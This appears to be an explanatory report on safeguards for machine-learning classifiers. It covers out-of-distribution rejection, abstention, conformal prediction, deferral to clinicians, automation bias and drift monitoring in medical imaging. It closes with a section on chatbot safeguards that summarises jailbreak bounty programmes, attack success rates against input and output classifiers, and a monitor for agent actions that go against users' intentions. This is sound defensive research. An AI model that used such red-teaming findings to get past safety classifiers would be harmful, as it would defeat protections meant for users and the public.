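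A threshold on softmax confidence can't replace this rule. Suppose a classifier trained only on pneumonia and healthy scans is used in a hospital that also sees a new disease. For one scan, the true probabilities are 9% pneumonia, 1% healthy and 90% new disease. For a second, they are 54%, 36% and 10%. Even a perfect classifier for the two known labels must make their probabilities add up to 100%, so it gives pneumonia 90% on the first scan and 60% on the second. With a threshold of 80%, it answers on the first scan, which probably shows the new disease, and refers the second, which probably doesn't. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, when deployment adds a single unknown label, no fixed confidence threshold is reliable in general.

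Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, leave room for an unknown class. They train one yes-or-no classifier per label, each with a logit g_i, and combine them as

p_i = e^(g_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(g_j))

The remaining probability, 1/(1 + Σ_j e^(g_j)), belongs to the unknown class. Suppose a knee X-ray gets logits of −1 for pneumonia and −4 for healthy. Ordinary softmax gives pneumonia a probability of 95%, while the new formula gives it 27% and the unknown class 72%. This works only if the separate classifiers have learned in training to give low logits to images that fit none of the labels. They learn this without seeing any unfamiliar images.

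### Better at spotting unfamiliar images, worse at spotting errors

One score can be better than another at detecting unfamiliar images but less useful to the hospital. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) compared energy with softmax confidence on a network trained on 200 kinds of everyday photograph. Energy was better at separating familiar images from photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals. It did this by giving misread familiar images scores closer to those of correctly read ones. This improves results on an OOD benchmark, where misread images still count as familiar, but a hospital would want to refer those images.

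Xia and Bouganis propose a combined score that mostly follows confidence unless the features look unusual. It multiplies the classifier's doubt, 1 minus its confidence, by

1 + e^(−b(S − a))

where S is a familiarity score. They set a to three standard deviations below the average S for familiar images, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation. If the classifier is 95% confident in its answer on an image of average familiarity, the factor is 1.05 and the doubt stays at about 5%. For an image five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4 and the doubt rises to 42%. But if the classifier's confidence is exactly 100%, the doubt is 0, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at 0. The joint rule adds its two terms, so it can still refer such an image.

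Developers don't know the density ratio in the joint rule, because p_out describes images they haven't seen. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore replace it with existing OOD scores. They tested this with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, and penalized an answer on an unfamiliar image three times as heavily as a wrong answer on a familiar one. On ImageNet, the version using the residual score beat softmax confidence on five of eight collections of unfamiliar images. For pictures of colorectal tissue, AURC fell from 0.218 to 0.149. With a different score, based on the size of the feature vector, the same rule did worse than softmax confidence on all eight. The optimal rule can therefore do worse than a simple threshold if its estimate of unfamiliarity is poor.

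They also trained a version that estimates the ratio from an unlabeled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a hospital could collect during use. When the training mixture and the test used the same kind of unfamiliar image, this version did best on five of seven collections. When the kinds differed, the versions trained only on familiar images often did better.

### Testing two thresholds together

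Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested the use of two scores together more broadly. Their system answers only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. They count an answer as correct only if the image is familiar and the label is right. *Precision* is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all familiar images that it answers correctly. F1 combines the two, so the system can't get a high F1 by answering only a few easy images.

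The table compares softmax confidence alone with the best result from adding a second score. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | F1, confidence alone | F1, best pair | AURC, confidence alone | AURC, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near OOD | 67.42 | 67.67 | 202.6 | 196.5 |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD | 57.03 | 59.16 | 368.1 | 313.1 |
| ImageNet, near OOD | 70.55 | 70.70 | 241.4 | 226.2 |
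| ImageNet, far OOD | 79.05 | 79.60 | 98.2 | 77.3 |

Adding a score helped most with images plainly unlike the training data and hardly at all with near-OOD images, which resemble the training data more closely. A chest X-ray showing an unfamiliar disease would be near OOD, so these results give little reason to expect a second threshold to catch it.

Under Li and colleagues' measures, two thresholds can never do worse than one, because they search for the best pair on the test images themselves and can set one threshold so low that it has no effect. The consistent advantage they report for two scores is therefore informative only for its size. For the table, they also picked the best of many second scores after seeing the results, which makes the gains look larger. In the same tests, Narasimhan and colleagues' rule did slightly better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 when it used the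 residual score, and slightly worse on ImageNet.

In a further experiment, closer to real use, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, then tested them on handwritten digits. Softmax confidence alone reached an F1 of 24.4, the OOD score alone 24.9, and both together 26.0. Adding the second threshold therefore raised F1 by 1.6 points over confidence alone, but choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lowered it by 5.9, because the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9. The best confidence threshold for the digits was 0.37, but the one chosen on the photographs was 0.93.

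### How retraining changes the checks

Developers sometimes retrain a classifier and keep the old thresholds. This is unsafe even if accuracy hasn't changed, because both checks depend on the network's features or probabilities.

Adversarial training can directly change a network's confidence. In the earlier TRADES example, the more robust network assigned pneumonia a probability of 80% on the unaltered scan, while the other network assigned it 90%. Both networks chose the right label, but a system with a confidence threshold of 85% would withhold the more robust network's answer and give the other's.

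The effect on input checks is harder to predict. Once a network stops using fragile features, a distance score might become more stable, or it might lose the features that made an unfamiliar image stand out. Either way, developers have to recalculate the score's averages and covariances, because the old ones were calculated from a different network.

The benefits don't simply add up either. In Joel and colleagues' tests, adversarial training combined with a detector beat each defence used alone only on lung CT.

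Li and colleagues tested other training methods, though not adversarial training, and found large effects on the checks. One method, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 77.8%. With softmax confidence alone, however, it raised AURC on the far-OOD test from 368 to 427, so the system became worse at deciding when to answer. With a nearest-neighbour score added as an input check, CutMix did better than ordinary training, with an AURC of 312 against 335. Which network is the better choice therefore depends on the checks the hospital uses.

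Better training can also help more than an extra check. Li and colleagues' SURE+ procedure combines several methods, including stronger augmentation and averaging the network's weights during training. With softmax confidence alone, SURE+ raised F1 on CIFAR-100 from 67.4 to 70.7 in the near-OOD test and from 57.0 to 61.4 in the far-OOD test. Adding the best second score to the ordinary network raised F1 by only 0.3 and 2.1 points.

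### Setting the thresholds in the right order

An input check also affects conformal prediction's guarantee, because it changes which cases receive prediction sets. Suppose developers set the conformal threshold on 1,000 labelled cases, and the sets miss the true label in 100 of them, so coverage is 90%. They then install an input check that rejects 200 of these cases.

The result depends on which cases the check rejects. If they come from a new scanner whose images are easy to read, the sets might have missed 4 of those 200 labels. That leaves 96 misses in the 800 accepted cases, and set coverage falls to 88%. If the rejected cases are difficult and account for 60 misses, 40 remain among the 800. Set coverage then rises to 95%, but the sets are larger than they need to be.

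The solution is to also apply the input check to the calibration cases and set the conformal threshold using only those that pass. Split conformal prediction requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the new case and the calibration cases all come independently from one distribution and go through the same fixed check, the accepted ones are still exchangeable, so the usual counting argument applies.

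The check must be fixed before the developers look at these cases. Suppose they try several input thresholds and keep the one that gives the smallest prediction sets on the calibration data. The choice then depends on the calibration cases but not on the new one, so they are no longer exchangeable. Developers can avoid this by working in a fixed order with separate data:

1. Train the classifier and stop changing it.
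2. Set the input check's threshold on one group of held-back images.
3. Run a second group of labelled images through the finished check.
4. Set the conformal threshold, or the confidence threshold for abstention, on the images that pass.

If the check accepts 95% of ordinary images, the developers need about 1,050 labelled cases in the second group to have 999 left for calibration. If they later change the classifier or the input threshold, they have to repeat the steps that follow it.

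Even then, the guarantee applies only to the mixture of cases in the calibration set. In the invented example, 400 of the 9,900 accepted images are unfamiliar. Suppose the developers calibrated on accepted ordinary images alone, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 90% of ordinary images but only 50% of unfamiliar ones. Coverage over all accepted images is then 88%. Without an input check, and with the same coverage in each group, it would be 86%, because unfamiliar images would make up 9% of the total instead of 4%. The input check recovers about half of the lost coverage. To recover the rest, the developers would have to include unfamiliar images in the calibration set in the same proportion as the hospital receives them.

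## Running the safeguards in a clinic: referred cases, human review and drift

When a safeguard stops a case, someone in the clinic has to deal with it. This can be a lot of work, as in screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. The screening software routinely rejects poor photographs.

### Rejected photographs in eye screening

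In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The operator takes four photographs, two of each eye. A quality algorithm checks that they show the right part of the retina and that the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If they fail, it reports within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so the operator can retake them while the patient is still in the chair.

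Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system at ten primary care sites, where existing staff ran it after four hours of training. Expert graders at a separate reading centre provided reference diagnoses for 852 patients. The system gave a result for 819 of them, a coverage of 96.1%. After statistical adjustment, it detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest.

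Reaching that coverage meant photographing some patients repeatedly. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, but 23.6% needed at least three retries. The same percentage needed drops to widen their pupils, which the system recommends when the operator can't get good enough images without them. Patients with cataracts needed more attempts.

The system never got usable images from the other 33 patients, and 10 of them (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of the patients it gave a result for. Abràmoff and colleagues call the two rates comparable, though with so few patients the true rate among those rejected could be from about 16% to 49%. Whatever the exact rate, a clinic can't treat a rejected patient as healthy. The system caught 173 of the 198 diseased patients it gave a result for. If the clinic sends all 33 rejected patients home, it finds 173 of the 208 diseased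 patients (83%), compared with 183 (88%) if it refers them all for an eye examination.

Google's researchers saw what those referrals cost when they took a similar system to Thailand, which has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the developers had trained the system on high-quality scans. (This figure counts images, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4% of patients rejected in the IDx-DR trial, which comes after all the retries.)

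Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image looked healthy, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections made the queues worse. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

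Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that lighting varied among the clinics and could affect image quality, so a developer's own rejection rate may poorly predict how many referrals a clinic will get. People also disagree about image quality. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%.

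A looser quality threshold would reduce referrals, but it would also let the system grade images in which disease may not be visible. The same paper cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have a significant eye problem. Google's team kept the threshold, but Beede explains that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected images alongside patients' medical records and referring only the patients who needed it. This saved some patients a journey but required time from specialists, who were already in short supply in the country.

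In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7% among 7,651 patients. The screening programme referred 31.5% of them because they had disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

### When a person's review reduces errors

Referring a case removes an error only if the classifier would have been wrong and the reviewer is right. If the classifier would have been right and the reviewer is wrong, referral adds one. The total number of errors is

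errors = (answered cases × selective risk) + (referred cases × h)

where h is the reviewers' error rate on the referred cases. In the invented hospital that used both an input check and an output check, 286 errors remained among the answered images, and the classifier would have misread 514 of the 2,090 it referred. If radiologists misread 5% of those, they make about 105 errors and the total is 391, down from 800 with no checks. If they misread 20%, the total is 704. Above about 25%, the hospital would do better to let the classifier answer.

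A hospital should measure h on cases that the safeguards refer. These tend to be blurred, unusual or ambiguous, so a radiologist who misreads 5% of ordinary scans may well misread a larger share of them. h also depends on whether the reviewer has seen the classifier's answer.

### Automation bias in mammography

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

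The table shows how often the readers chose the right category. The last column averages the other two, weighted by the experiment's 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Readers | Suggestion correct (%) | Suggestion wrong (%) | All 40 mammograms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

The suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced readers did better than someone who copied every suggestion. Even they got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

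The experiment probably makes the problem look larger than it would be in practice. Nobody would deploy a system that was wrong on 30% of cases, and even unaided radiologists often disagree about the exact category. The figures also don't show how well the same readers would have done on those 12 mammograms without the classifier. Still, these limitations don't easily explain a gap of 37 to 60 points. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch a classifier's mistakes can't assume they will catch as many as they would if they hadn't seen its answer. One precaution is to have the reader record an opinion before seeing that answer.

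### Learning which cases to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same fixed cost. In reality, the value of a referral depends on how well clinicians read that kind of case. *Learning to defer* uses data on both the classifier and the clinicians to decide who should answer. In its simplest form, the system defers a case with score s when

P(clinician wrong | s) < P(classifier wrong | s)

Suppose that at a score of 0.4 the classifier is wrong on 40% of cases and clinicians are wrong on 15%, so the system should defer to them. At a score of 0.02, the classifier might be wrong on 1% and clinicians on 2%, so the system should answer. Low confidence doesn't justify a referral if clinicians are just as likely to be wrong on the same cases.

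Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a deferral system of this type called CoDoC. It uses the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each case in a tuning set to learn the range of scores in which clinicians are more reliable than the classifier. It then defers cases in that range to a clinician and accepts the classifier's answer for the rest. It doesn't retrain the classifier or use the image.

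The researchers tested CoDoC on past cases. On UK mammograms, they compared it with the usual practice, in which two people read every case and arbitration settles disagreements. CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% at the same rate of missed cases, but only with three of the five commercial classifiers they tried.

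Those clinicians gave their opinions during ordinary work, before CoDoC existed. A clinician who receives only deferred cases knows that they were difficult for the software, and may read them differently. The learned range depends on both the clinicians and the classifier, so a hospital with less experienced staff would need to learn its own range.

A more recent British study used real readers for arbitration. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes how Google and several National Health Service organisations replaced the second of two human readers with an AI system. The cases came from 45,602 women, and 8,732 of them needed arbitration. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, saw the first reader's opinion and the system's output and made the final decision. The first readers had made their decisions years earlier without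 the system, so it could not have biased them.

The new arrangement was statistically no worse than two human readers at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women, and it needed an estimated 46% fewer human readings. But in 93 women who had cancer, the arbitrators overruled the system's correct recommendation, which is the opposite of automation bias. Most of these cancers were hard to see, and doctors had originally found them only between screening rounds or at the next one. Human review therefore removed many of the system's false alarms but also some of its most useful findings. Xi and Golden, who work for Google, call for better explanations and more trust among experts. However, an arbitrator who sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram has a sensible reason to disagree with the system, since most such alarms may be false.

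### How thresholds go stale

The same project ran the system live at 12 London screening sites, without letting it affect any woman's care. It processed 9,266 cases over about two months at each of two services. The researchers had earlier studied the system on 115,973 past screenings, and during the live run they found a distribution shift between those images and current ones. They monitored the share of women the system would have recalled and adjusted its threshold as they went.

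Any fixed threshold can become outdated in this way. Suppose developers set an input check to reject 5% of ordinary scans, and the scanner's manufacturer then changes how its software sharpens images. Unfamiliarity scores might rise until the check rejects 8%, which overloads the radiologists. The change might also make the classifier more confident without making it more accurate. Fewer cases would then fall below the confidence threshold and reach a radiologist, and the problem could go unnoticed because nobody complains about a shorter queue.

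Hospitals can't measure the classifier's error rate directly until the true diagnoses arrive, which may take months. Rejection rates, referral rates and average scores are available every day. A change in one of them gives staff a reason to check whether accuracy has fallen, though it doesn't prove that it has.

### A control chart for rejected scans

These daily figures vary by chance, so staff need a rule for when to react. *Statistical process control*, which factories developed to monitor production, supplies one. Take a hospital that checks 400 scans a day and normally rejects 5% of them, an average of μ = 20. If scans are independent, the standard deviation is

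σ = √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

A *three-sigma chart* raises an alarm when a day's count falls outside μ ± 3σ, which here means below 7 or above 33. If nothing has changed and the counts are roughly Gaussian, the chart raises a false alarm about once a year.

Suppose the true rejection rate then rises to 6.5%, or 26 scans a day. Most days still fall within the limits, and the chart takes a little over two weeks on average to raise an alarm. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart notices small, lasting changes sooner because it adds them up:

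S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − μ − k)

Here x is today's count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually σ/2. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h, commonly 4σ. With k = 2.2 and h = 17.4, five days after the change might look like this:

| Day | Scans rejected | Above the three-sigma limit of 33? | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | No | 1.8 |
| 2 | 29 | No | 8.6 |
| 3 | 25 | No | 11.4 |
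| 4 | 27 | No | 16.2 |
| 5 | 26 | No | 20.0 (alarm) |

Together, the five days are enough to raise an alarm, although none is unusual alone. A second sum, which tracks falls in the same way, would catch a check that had begun to let too much through, but adding it causes more false alarms. With these settings and both sums running, a hospital should expect a false alarm roughly every 170 days even if nothing changes. A higher h makes false alarms rarer but also delays real ones.

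Real counts also vary with the day of the week. If the emergency department supplies most of the weekend's scans, every Saturday may look like a change, so the hospital should compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays or chart the departments separately.

### A test by FDA researchers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, combined these charts with an unfamiliarity score. The score is the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the average features of the training images. They set the control limits at three standard deviations from the mean score of the training images and used them to flag individual images.

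| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images flagged (%) | Familiar images wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices seen from above or below | CT slices from other directions | 98.5 | 11.6 |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of medical image | 98.4 | 0.9 |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4 | 14.9 |

If the scores were Gaussian, three-sigma limits should flag only about 0.3% of familiar images, far less than the 11.6% and 14.9% here. The scores may not be Gaussian, and limits set on training images instead of a separate calibration set are probably too tight. Training the CT network on labelled examples of the unfamiliar slices also helped it detect them. An autoencoder trained on the same task flagged only 1.4% of those slices.

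For monitoring, they simulated 60 days with 100 images a day and charted each day's average score. In the CT simulation, the share of unfamiliar slices rose from at most 1% in the first month to between 3% and 5% in the second. The three-sigma chart raised an alarm on day 34, but most later days fell back inside its limits because four unfamiliar images in a hundred barely change the average. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change and then kept moving further from normal. In the chest X-ray simulation, where the share rose only to between 2% and 4%, CUSUM reacted on the first day of the change. It also responded quickly when children's X-rays began to arrive, although it had raised some false alarms before then.

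A detector that is too imprecise to reject single images can therefore still be useful as a monitor. If 4 of a day's 100 X-rays come from children, the third detector in the table correctly flags about 3 and wrongly flags about 14. That is too many to review every day, but a lasting rise in the total can signal that the incoming X-rays have changed. A change of hospital can also raise the total. When Zamzmi and colleagues set the method's limits using American chest X-rays, it flagged 85% of X-rays from a Spanish hospital.

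All these changes were sudden and artificial, and Zamzmi and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. In the simulation, the researchers knew that children's X-rays had arrived, but a hospital would see only that the scores had changed. The researchers claim that the charts adjust their limits to current data, but the method they describe sets those limits from the training images. Fixed limits are arguably safer here, because limits that follow recent data can slowly adapt to the drift they should detect.

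A hospital that sees an alarm can't tell whether the classifier has got worse or was never as good locally as its manufacturer reported, unless staff recorded its baseline performance earlier. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, recommend that hospitals test a new tool on local cases before clinical use, record its baseline performance, monitor it, and test it again after any workflow change that could affect its output. They use American mammography as a precedent, where the law already requires clinics to compare their findings with biopsy results every year.

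### What regulators ask for

American law lets a manufacturer use a *predetermined change control plan* to agree certain updates with the FDA in advance. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, recommends including a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer could use such a plan to adjust a threshold for each hospital without a new submission each time. Without a plan, the manufacturer may need new authorisation for a change that significantly affects safety or effectiveness, which gives it a reason to leave an outdated threshold in place.

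*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a broader FDA draft guidance from January 2025, covers the whole life of a device. Among other things, it recommends that manufacturers report performance for different groups of patients, explain how people will use the output, consider attacks that make a model err, and describe how they will monitor the device after sale. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

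The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk AI, which includes any AI that is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 15, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans may be part of the solution. Its makers must also take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Where hospitals control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

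These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law of July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and replaces August 2027. Until then, manufacturers must still follow the EU's medical-device rules, which require them to control risks and monitor their products after sale.

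None of these texts requires out-of-distribution rejection, abstention or an output check by name. A manufacturer has to show that the device is safe enough for its intended use and can choose how. This makes sense when the best method differs so much between tasks, but it means a buyer can't infer from an authorisation which safeguards a device contains.

Public information fills only part of the gap. The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices links to short summaries but has no entry for safeguards. The best-documented example is still the image-quality check in eye screening. Abràmoff and colleagues describe how it works and how often it rejected patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that a successor with a handheld camera uses essentially the same check. For other devices, a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer what happens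 to an unsuitable image, then confirm the answer by submitting one during local testing.

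## The same three stages in language models

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In imaging, a wrong output is a mistaken one, but a chat model's accurate answer can also be wrong to give if it would help someone cause harm. Developers guard against such answers at the same three stages: a classifier screens the request, *refusal training* teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a second classifier checks the answer as the model writes it.

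### One request and three safeguards

Suppose a user asks how to purify a legally restricted chemical. The input classifier scores the request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything above 0.5. This request scores 0.3 and passes.

The model then reads the request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main way of training it to decline, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters scored refusals higher than instructions for purifying such chemicals, the model will probably refuse.

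The model may still start to write instructions. The output classifier updates its score after every token. The score might be 0.1 after an opening sentence about laboratory safety, 0.3 after a list of equipment, and 0.6 when the first specific step appears, at which point the software stops the answer. A harmless question, such as why salt dissolves in water, should pass all three safeguards without the user noticing them.

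Adversarial training in imaging tries to keep the model's answer the same when someone alters the image. Refusal training has a different aim, but developers often combine the two by training the model to refuse even when a prompt is designed to make it comply. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires specific examples of failures, so developers have to keep updating the model as people discover new failures.

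### Why the guarantees from imaging do not carry over

An input check for a chest X-ray model can reject a knee X-ray because it looks unlike the training data. A chat model accepts any text, so rejecting unfamiliar inputs would often block harmless requests, such as a poem in Old Norse, and let through harmful ones written in short, ordinary sentences. Developers instead train the input classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text. Like outlier exposure, this approach may fail on kinds of harm that the examples don't cover.

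Harm also depends on meaning and context. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. The same answer could help a teacher, a defence planner or an attacker.

Language models also can't be given a useful certificate, because a certificate covers every change within a perturbation budget and no simple distance between texts tracks their meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse what a sentence means, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. Bengio and colleagues write that mathematical proofs of safety don't currently scale to large models, and that such proofs assume deployment will match the test conditions.

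Limits on selective risk and the guarantee of conformal prediction both require future cases to resemble the calibration cases. Users of a language model can break this assumption by rewording a refused request and trying again, whereas scans don't change in response to a classifier's rejections. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since users can adapt each one to the previous response. As with input checks on images, a threshold set on ordinary traffic controls only how many ordinary requests the system refuses.

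Finally, language models have no short list of correct outputs. Conformal prediction scores every possible label, which is impossible when the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. Software that checks a generated radiology report can compare it with the X-ray, but a chatbot's answer often has no such reference. Bengio and colleagues call human oversight impractical for chat applications with millions of users, so these applications usually refuse doubtful requests instead of referring them to a person.

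### Training the classifiers from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe input and output classifiers built at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They start from a *constitution*, a list of rules in plain language that names restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. They then build the classifiers in four steps:

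1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with answers to them.
2. Software makes varied copies of these examples, much like augmentation for images, and adds automatically generated attacks.
3. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text to limit needless refusals.
4. They train two existing language models further on the result, one to judge requests and one to judge answers.

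If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available input classifier that also uses a constitution. Its training data include harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary as harmful ones but a different intent, such as requests from journalists or people who support victims. These examples make the classifier less likely to rely on alarming words alone.

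The output classifier has to judge unfinished answers, although each training label describes a complete one. Let z_t be its logit after t tokens. The simplest score is σ(z_t), but the system can't take back text that the user has already seen, and one score above the threshold ends the answer. What matters in use is therefore the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues move gradually from one to the other during training:

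score_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max_{s ≤ t} σ(z_s)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If three tokens have separate scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the third token's combined score is 0.4 at the start of training and 0.7 at the end. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would influence the adjustments.

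### What the first version stopped, and what it cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to most questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical deployment.

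The researchers then took a random sample of the testers' prompts and added the safeguards one at a time.

| Safeguards in use | Prompts that produced a harmful answer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Refusal training | 14 |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2 |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5 |

Refusal training removed about an eighth of the harmful answers, the input classifier removed six-sevenths of the rest, and the output classifier removed three-quarters of what remained. The comparison probably understates the effect of refusal training, because the testers were writing prompts for a model that already had it.

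A later version had far fewer needless refusals. In automated tests with attack prompts about chemical weapons, the attack success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to less than 5% with both classifiers. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the table because the automated tests included only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training. In the earlier sample, 16% of prompts worked on such a model and 14% still worked after refusal training, so refusal training left about 88% of the successful prompts working.

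On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate judgments with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. The same sentence can be harmless or harmful depending on the question it answers. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, so the researchers looked for a first check that used little compute to identify which exchanges needed the classifier.

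They settled on a *linear probe*. It reuses the features ψ that the chat model has already computed at all its layers, multiplies them by learned weights W, and turns the result into a probability:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The paper traces the practice of starting with a test that needs little computation to image recognition. In 2001, Viola and Jones used such a test to discard most images that didn't contain the target object.

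In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The system then combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, z is −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier's score would outweigh the probe's alarm and the answer would continue.

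The table compares four designs. A serious failure means that an attack obtained answers to more than five target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures found | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
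| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The final system clearly adds much less computation than the first version, about 1% compared with 23.7% by Anthropic's figures. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker than it looks in the table. With one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 28 per million, which is above the 19 per million found for the older design. The researchers also changed the target questions and the payments between some of the tests.

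Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first version. A fairer baseline is the 0.073% in the table, which comes from their own rebuilt version of the older design. The final system refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate ones, but still only one in 2,000. Anthropic staff wrote both papers, so outside tests would make the results more convincing.

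People have still found ways past these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of such attacks across the industry is falling but remains relatively high.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports a similar combination of refusal training and classifiers. The training also lets the model refuse more kinds of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Whenever the model uses tools, such as a web browser, a separate monitor looks for actions that go against its users' or developers' intentions. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, which Varshney would call a procedural safeguard.

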